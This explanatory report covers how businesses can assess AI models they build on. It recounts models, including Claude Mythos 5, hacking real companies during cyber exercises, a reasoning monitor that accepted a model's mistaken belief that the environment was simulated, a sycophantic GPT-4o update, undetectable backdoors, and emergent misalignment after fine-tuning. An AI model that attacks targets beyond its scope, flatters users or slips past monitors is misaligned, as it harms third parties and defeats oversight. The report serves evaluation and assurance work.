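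Meta attributed the failure to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also attributed the access to a misconfigured test environment, and promised to review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and notification with outside testers. Gemini entered three companies' systems, but Google said that the model had stopped by itself in each case and that its safety checks had worked, so the company had no need to announce the matter, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

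Anthropic used the word "misconfiguration" too, but it also described a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. The difference matters for allocating responsibility, because a misconfiguration is a mistake by the owner of a control, while a misunderstanding means that two companies had different ideas of what the control was supposed to do. Anthropic acknowledged that both sides could have checked the internet connection beforehand and watched the logs, and it approached the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular admitted human error in choosing the name and now plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers.

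In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected misconfiguration as an excuse when the stakes are so high and called for federal rules on testing and containment. Such rules would be easy to write for isolation, because whether a machine can reach the internet is a yes-or-no question that anyone can test. The isolation failure was an ordinary lapse of the kind that responsibility matrices can prevent.

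Responsibility for what the models did once they were online is harder to assign. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access, which would have been harmless if true. But another company controlled the connection, which was open, and the false statement gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models.

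Anthropic later revised its view, concluding in an alignment assessment that its models had also been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulated results apply to real situations.

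In the same assessment, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents. The classifiers it ships with one of its public models would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show how a second control can repeat the first one's mistake.

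Monitoring was also difficult because it depended on context. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A hacking test produces logs full of attacks, so existing tools flag most of what the model is supposed to do. A monitor can identify an attack on the wrong target only if it has been given the scope of the exercise.

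Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, sets out practices for outside testers that use its models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and give their monitors the scope of the exercise. Prompts should tell the model that it must not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. That instruction remains correct even if a tester leaves a connection open, so Anthropic's control no longer depends on the tester's.

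An instruction works as a control only if the model obeys it. In a separate test in July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. The prompt named the networks they could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

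## What a customer can verify about an opaque model

An instruction or a filter is worth relying on only if someone has checked that it works. Card security controls are fairly easy to check because each has a pass/fail test and the provider's result holds in the customer's setting. A foundation model is opaque, meaning that nobody, including its provider, can predict or verify its behaviour by reading its code, weights or documents, so the builder has to judge it from other evidence.

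### What the shop can collect

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it covers | What it shows about the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | The model provider | Tests the provider chose and ran | Known weaknesses that the shop should test for |
| Benchmark scores | The provider or researchers | A fixed set of questions | Whether one model does better than another on those questions |
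| Security certificates | An auditor the provider pays | Access to systems, handling of data, management procedures | How well the provider protects the shop's emails, but not what the assistant replies |
| Outside test reports | Government institutes and specialist evaluators | Mostly severe misuse, such as hacking and weapons | Very little about returns or refunds |
| The shop's own tests through the API | The shop | The whole assistant, on emails the shop chooses | How often it fails on emails of that kind |

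A system card is a longer version of a model card that also reports the provider's tests of the safeguards around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major release. A card can be useful as a list of warnings. If the provider reports that the model sometimes follows injected instructions, the shop knows it needs a cap on refunds. But the provider chose the tests and wrote the prompts without having seen the shop's returns policy.

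Cards also leave out a lot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several stricter. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Because the index measures disclosure, a company could score well with a model that behaves badly. The index covers the flagship models of May 2025, which the companies have since replaced.

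The breakdown is more useful to a builder than the average. Companies scored 75% for disclosures about downstream mitigations, such as the safeguards they recommend to builders, but 37% for the mitigations in their own models and 32% for the models' risks. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a customer can't tell how much of a high test score comes from the model having seen the questions before. Companies also didn't publish enough for outsiders to repeat their tests of the models' safeguards.

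A builder that downloads a model may get even less information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository, in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had some safety-specific content. But the safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without the test method, the failures observed or the conditions that make them more likely. Many cards also omitted whether the developer had trained the model on another model's output, so a builder may not know which model's behavior it is inheriting. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance material a card contained.

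Certificates for model providers cover much the same topics as those for other cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer customers SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which concern security and data handling. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had also obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages AI. None of these audits tests how the model replies to a customer's question about a swollen battery. SOC 2's optional category on processing integrity comes closest, but it concerns whether a system processes data completely and as specified, and nobody has specified the right reply to every possible email. The shop should still read the certificates, since its customers' addresses pass through the provider's servers.

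Large providers also publish safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. These frameworks have little to do with refunds, but one weakness is relevant. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and several relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". An assessor can't pass or fail a control against such vague terms.

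### How much a clean test proves

Only the shop's own tests show how its own assistant behaves. For some failures, such as misstating a 14-day returns period, each reply is plainly right or wrong. But a model may answer a question correctly 999 times and then get it wrong, whereas a firewall rule has the same effect on every server that uses it. Most services choose words with some randomness, and customers phrase the same question in many ways, so a test of a model estimates a failure rate.

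Suppose the shop runs *n* test conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

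| Conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. Still, a shop that answers 60,000 emails a year could pass 10,000 tests without a fault and then send 18 bad replies a year. Those replies would be a nuisance if they gave the wrong returns period, but could start a fire if they led customers to charge swollen batteries. One failure in the tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

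The bound depends on the tests being independent, which large test sets often are not. Goh and colleagues tested two Singapore government chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to make 21 harder variants of each, 33,600 in all. If a chatbot passed all 33,600, the rule of three would give a limit of about 90 failures per million. But variants of one prompt may well succeed or fail together. If each group of 21 behaves like a single test, *n* is only 1,600 and the limit is about 1,900 per million. The right figure is probably in between.

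At this scale, another language model usually marks the replies. If it catches only a share *s* of the bad ones, the upper limit on the rate of bad replies becomes 3/(*s* × *n*), so missing half of them doubles the limit. Goh and colleagues advise checking the marking model against human judgement. This check matters more if the marking model and the assistant share blind spots, as language models often do.

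Finally, the bound applies only if nobody is searching for failures. Customers hit a bad input by chance, but a fraudster tries different wordings until one works and then uses it every day. At a failure rate of 300 per million, 10,000 random attempts would give him a 95% chance of at least one success, and he will need far fewer if he learns from each refusal. A clean test on ordinary emails is therefore good evidence about how the model handles the returns policy, but poor evidence about whether it resists prompt injection.

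### Whether a result holds in the customer's setting

The provider can run far more tests than the shop and count failures across millions of conversations. But even if the overall failure rate is only 0.1%, the model could fail every time on a type of question that makes up one conversation in a thousand. If those are the questions put to shops with unusual returns policies, such a shop's assistant would fail every time even though the provider's figure is accurate.

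*Safety Under Scaffolding* (March 2026) compared six models tested directly with the same models inside scaffolds, programs that divide a task and pass the pieces to the model, in 60,112 cases. When scaffolds relayed the benchmark's instructions, there was one additional failure for every 14 cases. The change in format may explain some of the additional failures, because a scaffold can turn a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one that the safety instructions weren't written for.

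In the same study, the presence and type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. A provider could reasonably conclude that ordinary engineering changes its scores fairly little. But the general safety score a builder relies on depends heavily on the benchmark's questions, which probably don't cover torches. The effect of a scaffold also varied between benchmarks, so the shop could not just subtract seven points from every score. The study tested generic scaffolds, not companies' finished products, which add their own documents, tools and filters.

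Even short standing instructions can greatly change a model's safety results. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), a small model specialised for security work passed 54.25% of a safety test without standing instructions and 93% with them. Larger commercial models may be less sensitive. Because the builder writes these instructions, a provider's figure can be too low for a careful builder's product or too high for a careless one's.

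A score obtained through an API may also reflect the provider's filter more than its model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because their providers' filters blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The other models scored between 0.17 and 0.89. A builder that uses the same API with the same filter gets that protection, but one that reaches the model through a cloud platform with different settings may not. The filter is also little help with the battery, because a worried customer's question does not look like an attack.

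Testing the whole assistant avoids most of these problems. Goh and colleagues recommend connecting the tests to a single endpoint for the whole application, so that they cover the prompts, documents and filters together, as a user would encounter them. The shop can also use this approach to check for some failures that no provider could. To look for unequal treatment, for instance, it could take 500 real complaints, rewrite each in halting English, and compare the refunds. Waiting for the pattern to show in its records would take longer, because the shop would need about 1,500 comparable emails from each group to distinguish a refund rate of 60% from one of 55%.

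Goh and colleagues set no general pass mark for test scores, because acceptable risk differs between organisations, and suggest using early results as a baseline. They also warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that a poor one does not have to rule out a launch if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely. Condition two therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which the builder must choose a tolerable failure rate and test against it.

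### Backdoors that no test can find

Ordinary testing looks for failures that nobody planned. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked what a customer could find if the supplier meant to deceive it. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the answer when the input contains a secret trigger. The company then sells applicants a tiny change to their application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

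Their more general proof covers any classifier that the customer can only query. The supplier alters the classifier so that it checks whether the fine details of its input encode a valid digital signature and, if so, switches its answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, though anyone can verify it. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, assuming that nobody can forge the signatures. Running more tests doesn't help, because a test input will practically never contain a valid signature by chance.

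A further proof, more alarming but narrower, covers a customer who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple training methods, very different from those behind modern language models, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In its scenario, the supplier follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

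Neither proof suggests that any model provider has planted a backdoor, and a well-known provider would lose a great deal if caught. The danger is more plausible for a business that downloads a model fine-tuned by a stranger. Further training may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. They suggest that a supplier could prove it ran an agreed training procedure with random numbers it did not choose. But this works only if the customer knows which procedure to ask for, and most customers hire a supplier because they lack that knowledge.

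Later work has ruled out planting such a backdoor by mislabelling training examples alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that if a model can learn the trigger from these examples, a defender who has the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn it too, by repeating the training. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters agreed with the theory.

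Kaneko's result does not cover the 2022 constructions, which hide the trigger through the randomness of training or in the model itself. He cites later work that writes a backdoor directly into a language model's weights. His result also concerns reconstructing a trigger from known examples, which is easier than discovering that a backdoor exists, and a customer using an API has neither the examples nor the weights.

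### What access outside evaluators get

Most builders can only send queries to the model. An API was the most common form of release among the models that Stanford's annual AI Index tracked in 2025, according to Help Net Security's summary, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access and argues that queries alone are not enough even for a professional auditor.

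| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input | Run test sets and try attacks by hand or by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Use that information to guide attacks |
| White-box | Weights, internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune | Run much stronger attacks, study causes and look for dormant abilities |
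| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Trace problems to decisions in development and design better tests |

Testing a model only through queries is limited mainly because there are too many possible inputs to try, so an auditor must guess where to look. The auditor also can't study the provider's filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access, which lets an auditor inspect the model's internals, need not leak the weights, because the auditor could run its analyses on the provider's machines without being able to copy the model.

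*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) rates queries more highly. It treats them as the minimum an audit needs, and notes that they are easy to repeat and reflect how the system behaves in use. The two positions are compatible because they suit different questions. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could ever help build a weapon needs to look inside it, because failing to find a prompt that elicits such help proves little. The shop wants to know how often its assistant misstates the returns policy. Querying the finished product is the right way to test that, and access to the weights would add almost nothing.

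Since 2024, some evaluators have had more than query access. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two institutes received prototype safeguards, versions of systems with some protections removed, and internal information about how the safeguards worked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, read some of GPT-5's hidden reasoning for its August 2025 report, and OpenAI answered its questions about the model's development. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this was grey-box and outside-the-box access. Neither company reported sharing model weights.

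Providers still choose whether to give outsiders access, and Wan and colleagues found that only some let them test models before release. The evaluators also concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which a provider can work to control without knowing much about the customer. A shop can read their reports but can't commission them, and it will learn mostly about risks it doesn't have.

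### Closed-source software and fraud filters

This problem may be familiar to security managers, because companies already run closed-source programs whose code they have never seen. No amount of testing proves such a program free of flaws. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a supplier could hide a backdoor in a program without leaving a trace in its source code. Companies manage these risks by installing patches, limiting what each program can reach and watching for odd behaviour. These methods also work for a product built on a model, and the €100 threshold is one of them.

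The objection is largely right about backdoors, which are an old problem of trust in suppliers. It is weaker about ordinary faults, because the vendor of closed-source software can still read the code, find the faulty line, correct it and check which other functions use it. A model provider can't point to the numbers that produced the advice about the battery. It can retrain the model until such replies become rarer, but it can't show in the same way that the fault has gone or that nothing else has changed. Very large programs can surprise their makers too, so this is a difference of degree, though a big one. A software customer can rely on the vendor's knowledge of the product, but often nobody has the equivalent knowledge of a model.

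The comparison with fraud filters is harder to answer because banks know their filters miss some fraud and block some honest customers, and no supervisor expects the filters to be perfect. A control can evidently work without a pass/fail test for every case if someone sets a target error rate and measures the actual rate.

Fraud filters have some advantages, however. They choose among a few outcomes, such as approving, refusing or referring a payment. Cardholders complain about charges they didn't make, so the bank soon learns about many of the frauds it missed. The size of the payment also limits the loss. Only some of the shop's failures share these features.

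| Failure | Can someone mark a single reply right or wrong? | Will the shop hear about failures in use? | Is the loss limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy statement | Yes | Usually, when the customer tries to return the goods | Yes, roughly to the price of the goods |
| Refund triggered by an email | Yes, from the order records | Yes, if it reconciles its refunds | Yes, by the threshold and a daily cap |
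| Leaked personal data | Yes | Seldom, because the recipient may not mention it | No |
| Unequal treatment | No, it shows only across many replies | Only if it looks | No, it grows until someone notices |
| Harmful advice | Only with expert knowledge | Seldom, until somebody is hurt | No |

The shop can manage wrong policy statements and fraudulent refunds much as a bank manages card fraud, by measuring how often they happen and absorbing the losses. Access control already deals with the data leak. The shop has to measure unequal treatment deliberately, but it has the records to do so.

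The comparison with fraud filters offers little reassurance about harmful advice. Such advice is rare, so the shop would need millions of clean conversations to put a tight upper bound on its rate, and it would seldom learn of the cases it missed. The shop would do better to keep the model from answering emails about possible hazards. Its software could forward to an employee any email that mentions a battery, smoke or an injury, and the shop could check that rule with a pass/fail test. The rule would still miss a customer who describes a hazard in other words, for example by writing only that her torch has gone a funny shape.

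## Changes after the assessment: updates, retirement and fine-tuning

The shop's test results describe its assistant as it was on the day of the tests. They can become outdated if the provider changes the system behind the model's name or withdraws the model, or if the builder retrains it.

### Snapshots and aliases

A builder chooses a model by putting its name in each request. A snapshot is a fixed version, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot at any time. A builder that uses an alias automatically gets both the improvements and any new faults.

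Model names don't always show whether they are aliases or fixed snapshots. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation. According to its *Models overview*, Anthropic typically moved an older model's alias to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, and advised builders to use the dated names in live products.

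OpenAI gives similar advice about chat-latest, an alias for the model that ChatGPT currently uses. Its *Changelog* records four updates to chat-latest between late June and late November 2026, and each time OpenAI recommended a different model for production. A company that builds on chat-latest despite this advice has little ground to complain when the model changes.

A safety result obtained through the API can go out of date even if the builder keeps using the same model snapshot. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but the promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which picks each word. Anthropic expects changes to these components to make only minor differences. However, responsibility matrices assign the safety classifiers to the provider, and a provider's filter can account for a model's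 entire score on a safety benchmark.

A bug fix can have a similar effect. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI corrected a fault in how both models processed images, but didn't change the models' names. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The shop's assistant asks for photographs of damaged goods, so any tests from the first three days would have understated how well it reads those photographs.

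### How much behaviour has drifted

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Say correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
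| The same code, once extra text around it is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Directly answer a question it should refuse | 21% | 5% |
| Answer such a question inside a well-known jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Put a yes or no in brackets exactly as instructed | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The code result is the most useful to a builder. GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems, but it now put formatting marks around its code, so a program that ran the output directly would fail. The shop's software also expects refund requests in a fixed format, so an update that a provider reasonably considers an improvement, even to safety, could stop those requests from working.

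The drop in prime-number accuracy is less alarming than it looks because it reflects how GPT-4 responded to one style of prompt more than its mathematical ability. The June version mostly skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for and called almost every number composite. Half the numbers were prime, so it scored about 50%. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Random variation does not explain the differences. When Chen and colleagues asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, the March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version 7.0%, while 27% of the answers changed between versions. However, they compared two dated snapshots, so a builder that kept its product on the March version would have seen none of these changes until OpenAI retired that version. Chen and colleagues also cite ChatLog, an earlier project that tracked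 ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts below 5%.

More recent work has found that a model's behaviour can change while its API name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues sent long conversations to ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API name that OpenAI can redirect to a different version. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed the second time. The paper adds that neither this study nor that of Chen and colleagues specifies how small a change its method could detect. If such a study finds no drift, a builder can't tell whether the model stayed the same or the test was too coarse to detect a change.

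### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

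According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an OpenAI model update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the tests used to decide the release measured sycophancy.

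A builder relying on the provider's testing would therefore have seen no problem in the results, even though the provider had followed its process. The fault would also have mattered to the shop, because a model that leans towards agreement may grant refunds that the returns policy does not allow. Customers who get their money back seldom complain, so complaints would be unlikely to reveal the fault.

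It is unclear whether any builders received the flattering version. OpenAI's explanation covers only ChatGPT. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update had not yet reached the API, while The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that an API alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. Builders had some warning about this alias. OpenAI recommended it only for trying out the latest chat improvements, and in March the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had called it risky to build on because it changed without warning. He also noticed that OpenAI had left the latest update at the time out of its API changelog. Developers who wanted a more stable model could use GPT-4.1, which had a dated snapshot.

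OpenAI afterwards promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality. It has continued to change models without renaming them, but with notice. In February 2026, for example, it announced an update that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone in both ChatGPT and the API.

### Notice of retirement

A builder that avoids aliases can use its chosen snapshot only until the provider retires it, after which requests fail. The table compares the minimum notice that OpenAI promises, and that Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations*, with recent cases.

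| Type of model | Promised notice | Recent case | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5, ending 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-4.1, ending 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| OpenAI, specialised variant | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex, ending 1 April 2027 | 182 days |
| OpenAI, preview | As little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview, ending 1 February 2027 | 88 days |
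| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5, ending 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave about half the promised minimum notice for GPT-4.1, and its schedule lists no reason. In 2025, Anthropic gave customers more than six months to move off Claude Opus 3, but every retirement it has announced in 2026 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice.

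Cloud platforms that resell a model may set their own upgrade and retirement dates. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft planned to start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on Azure automatically on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before retiring the model. An automatic upgrade keeps the product running, but on a model the builder may not have tested. A shutdown would arguably be safer for the shop, since staff can answer the mail for a few days but can't easily take back promises an untested model has made.

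Anthropic's 60-day notice period is short for a regulated builder. Few companies publish how long revalidation takes, but US medical device rules give a rough idea. If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally needs a new clearance. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on routine applications within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer spends answering questions. That target alone is longer than the notice period, and the manufacturer has to test the new model before it can apply.

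However, the builder does not have to wait for the notice, because Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. A manufacturer that starts revalidating on the day a model comes out and needs five months to finish can count on at least seven months of approved use. Most models have lasted somewhat longer than a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a snapshot dated 29 September 2025, lasted 14 months, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16. OpenAI may also sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, though probably not at a price a small builder would pay.

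A builder can also lose a control by moving to a new model. Temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is, and a builder may lower it to make replies more repeatable. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards and GPT-6 Astra accept only the default value. A builder who moves to one of them can no longer adjust temperature and loses any evidence that depended on a custom value.

Companies in the middle of the chain may pass these notices on. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. It listed a replacement for each model, but customers had to update their workflows themselves.

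### One forced migration

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on GPT-4.1. On 14 October 2026 the shop learns that the model will stop working on 14 January and that OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna instead. Those three months include Christmas, when the shop has the most mail and the least time for testing. If it keeps its tests in OpenAI's Evals tool, it also has to move them before that tool shuts down on 30 November.

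The shop's most urgent job is to record the old model's behaviour by sending GPT-4.1 a few thousand past emails and storing the replies. After 14 January, the shop will have no way to find out what the old assistant would have said.

The application builder can then test the replacement model. In the table, a row of the responsibility matrix needs to be reassessed if its evidence came from the old model.

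| Failure | What the shop tests again | What carries over | Does the row reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy statement | 1,000 questions about returns | The software check that blocks any period other than 14 days | Partly |
| Leaked personal data | Whether order lookups still arrive in the right format | The limits on which orders the software fetches | No |
| Refund triggered by an email | The set of test attacks, with the shop's filter on | The €100 threshold and the daily cap | Yes, including how often model and filter fail together |
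| Harmful advice | Replies to hazard emails that get past the forwarding rule | The forwarding rule | Yes, for those emails |
| Unequal treatment | All 500 complaints, in fluent and halting English | Nothing | Yes |
| Changed behaviour | Old and new replies to the same emails | The stored replies | Yes |

The controls that carry over are all in the shop's own software. This is another reason to prefer them where they exist, since the shop builds them once but has to replace the evidence about the model every year or so.

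Testing costs far less in model fees than in staff time. At OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Luna, 10,000 conversations of 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each would cost about $5.50. An employee who takes two minutes to check each reply needs about 33 hours to check 1,000, and someone may then have to rewrite the standing instructions and start again.

When OpenAI retires a model, the application builder pays for the switch. OpenAI recommends a replacement, publishes a migration guide and advises customers to compare both models on representative requests, but it does not promise that the replacement will behave like the old model. Thousands of builders then run many of the same tests. OpenAI could reduce this duplication by publishing how the two models differ in following formats, refusing requests and resisting injected instructions. Each builder would still have to test the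 replacement against its own policies and its customers' requests.

### What fine-tuning does to safety training

The shop might also change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it on 2,000 replies from its best employees so that the assistant picks up their tone. Although nothing in the replies is harmful, the tuned model may be less safe than the one the provider tested.

Qi and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects safety training in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, sent the tuned models 330 harmful requests, and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Ten examples written to break the safety training were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests, and the tuning cost less than $0.20. Ordinary data had a weaker effect. After training on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless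 instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of fully harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. The added examples all show a model doing what someone asked, so training on them probably undoes some of the earlier training to refuse.

Alpaca is much larger than the shop's archive, and both models are now old. The direction of the effect matters more to the shop than its size. The shop would have tested the tuned assistant on returns and refunds, and could have found that it handled both better.

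In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model responds to a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions chosen to show the effect, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving people or offering dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions written beforehand.

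Models tuned on secure code did not misbehave, and neither did models tuned on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehavior, which seems to have come from examples that showed a model quietly harming the person it was helping.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2025 with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless sports advice, in open models with as few as half a billion parameters. In some models, up to 40% of replies were misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but varied across questions. They tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

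A support archive with some careless product advice in it slightly resembles these training sets. But nearly every answer in those sets was bad, whereas a shop's archive would contain few bad answers. The erosion that Qi and colleagues measured is the more realistic concern for the shop, because it requires no bad examples.

### Who answers for the tuned model

The case for holding the builder accountable for a fine-tuned model is that the builder chose the data and wanted the change, and the provider's tests were accurate for the model it released. The EU similarly treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model heavily enough as the provider of the modified model.

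The argument works well for downloaded weights. But if the provider hosts the tuning, the argument would make the shop responsible for refusals it cannot competently check, while the provider could automatically run its refusal tests on the tuned model before switching it on. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal calculations before tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If that result holds up, the provider could give advance warning to builders who have only API access and so cannot make the prediction themselves.

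For hosted tuning, CoSAI's rule that the provider is accountable should therefore mean that the provider repeats its own safety tests. The rule should not cover how the tuned assistant performs the shop's tasks. If the assistant misstates the returns period because an employee's old replies did, the shop supplied the error and only the shop can find it.

Providers can also avoid the question by withdrawing the service. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from creating new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. It retires fine-tuned models along with their base models, so a builder using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January, by which time it will no longer be able to fine-tune a replacement with OpenAI.

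### A trigger for fresh checks

Under PCI DSS Requirement 6.5.1, a company that changes a system must document the reason and the security impact, get approval, test the change and have a way to return the system to a secure state. After a significant change, it must also confirm that all applicable requirements are in place on the affected systems (Requirement 6.5.2) and, under other requirements, run new vulnerability scans and penetration tests. This works because the company that must repeat the checks has usually made the change itself.

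When a builder uses a model through an API, the provider knows that the model has changed, but only the builder can judge whether the change matters for its application. An equivalent rule would have to list the events that must be reported and specify who reports each one.

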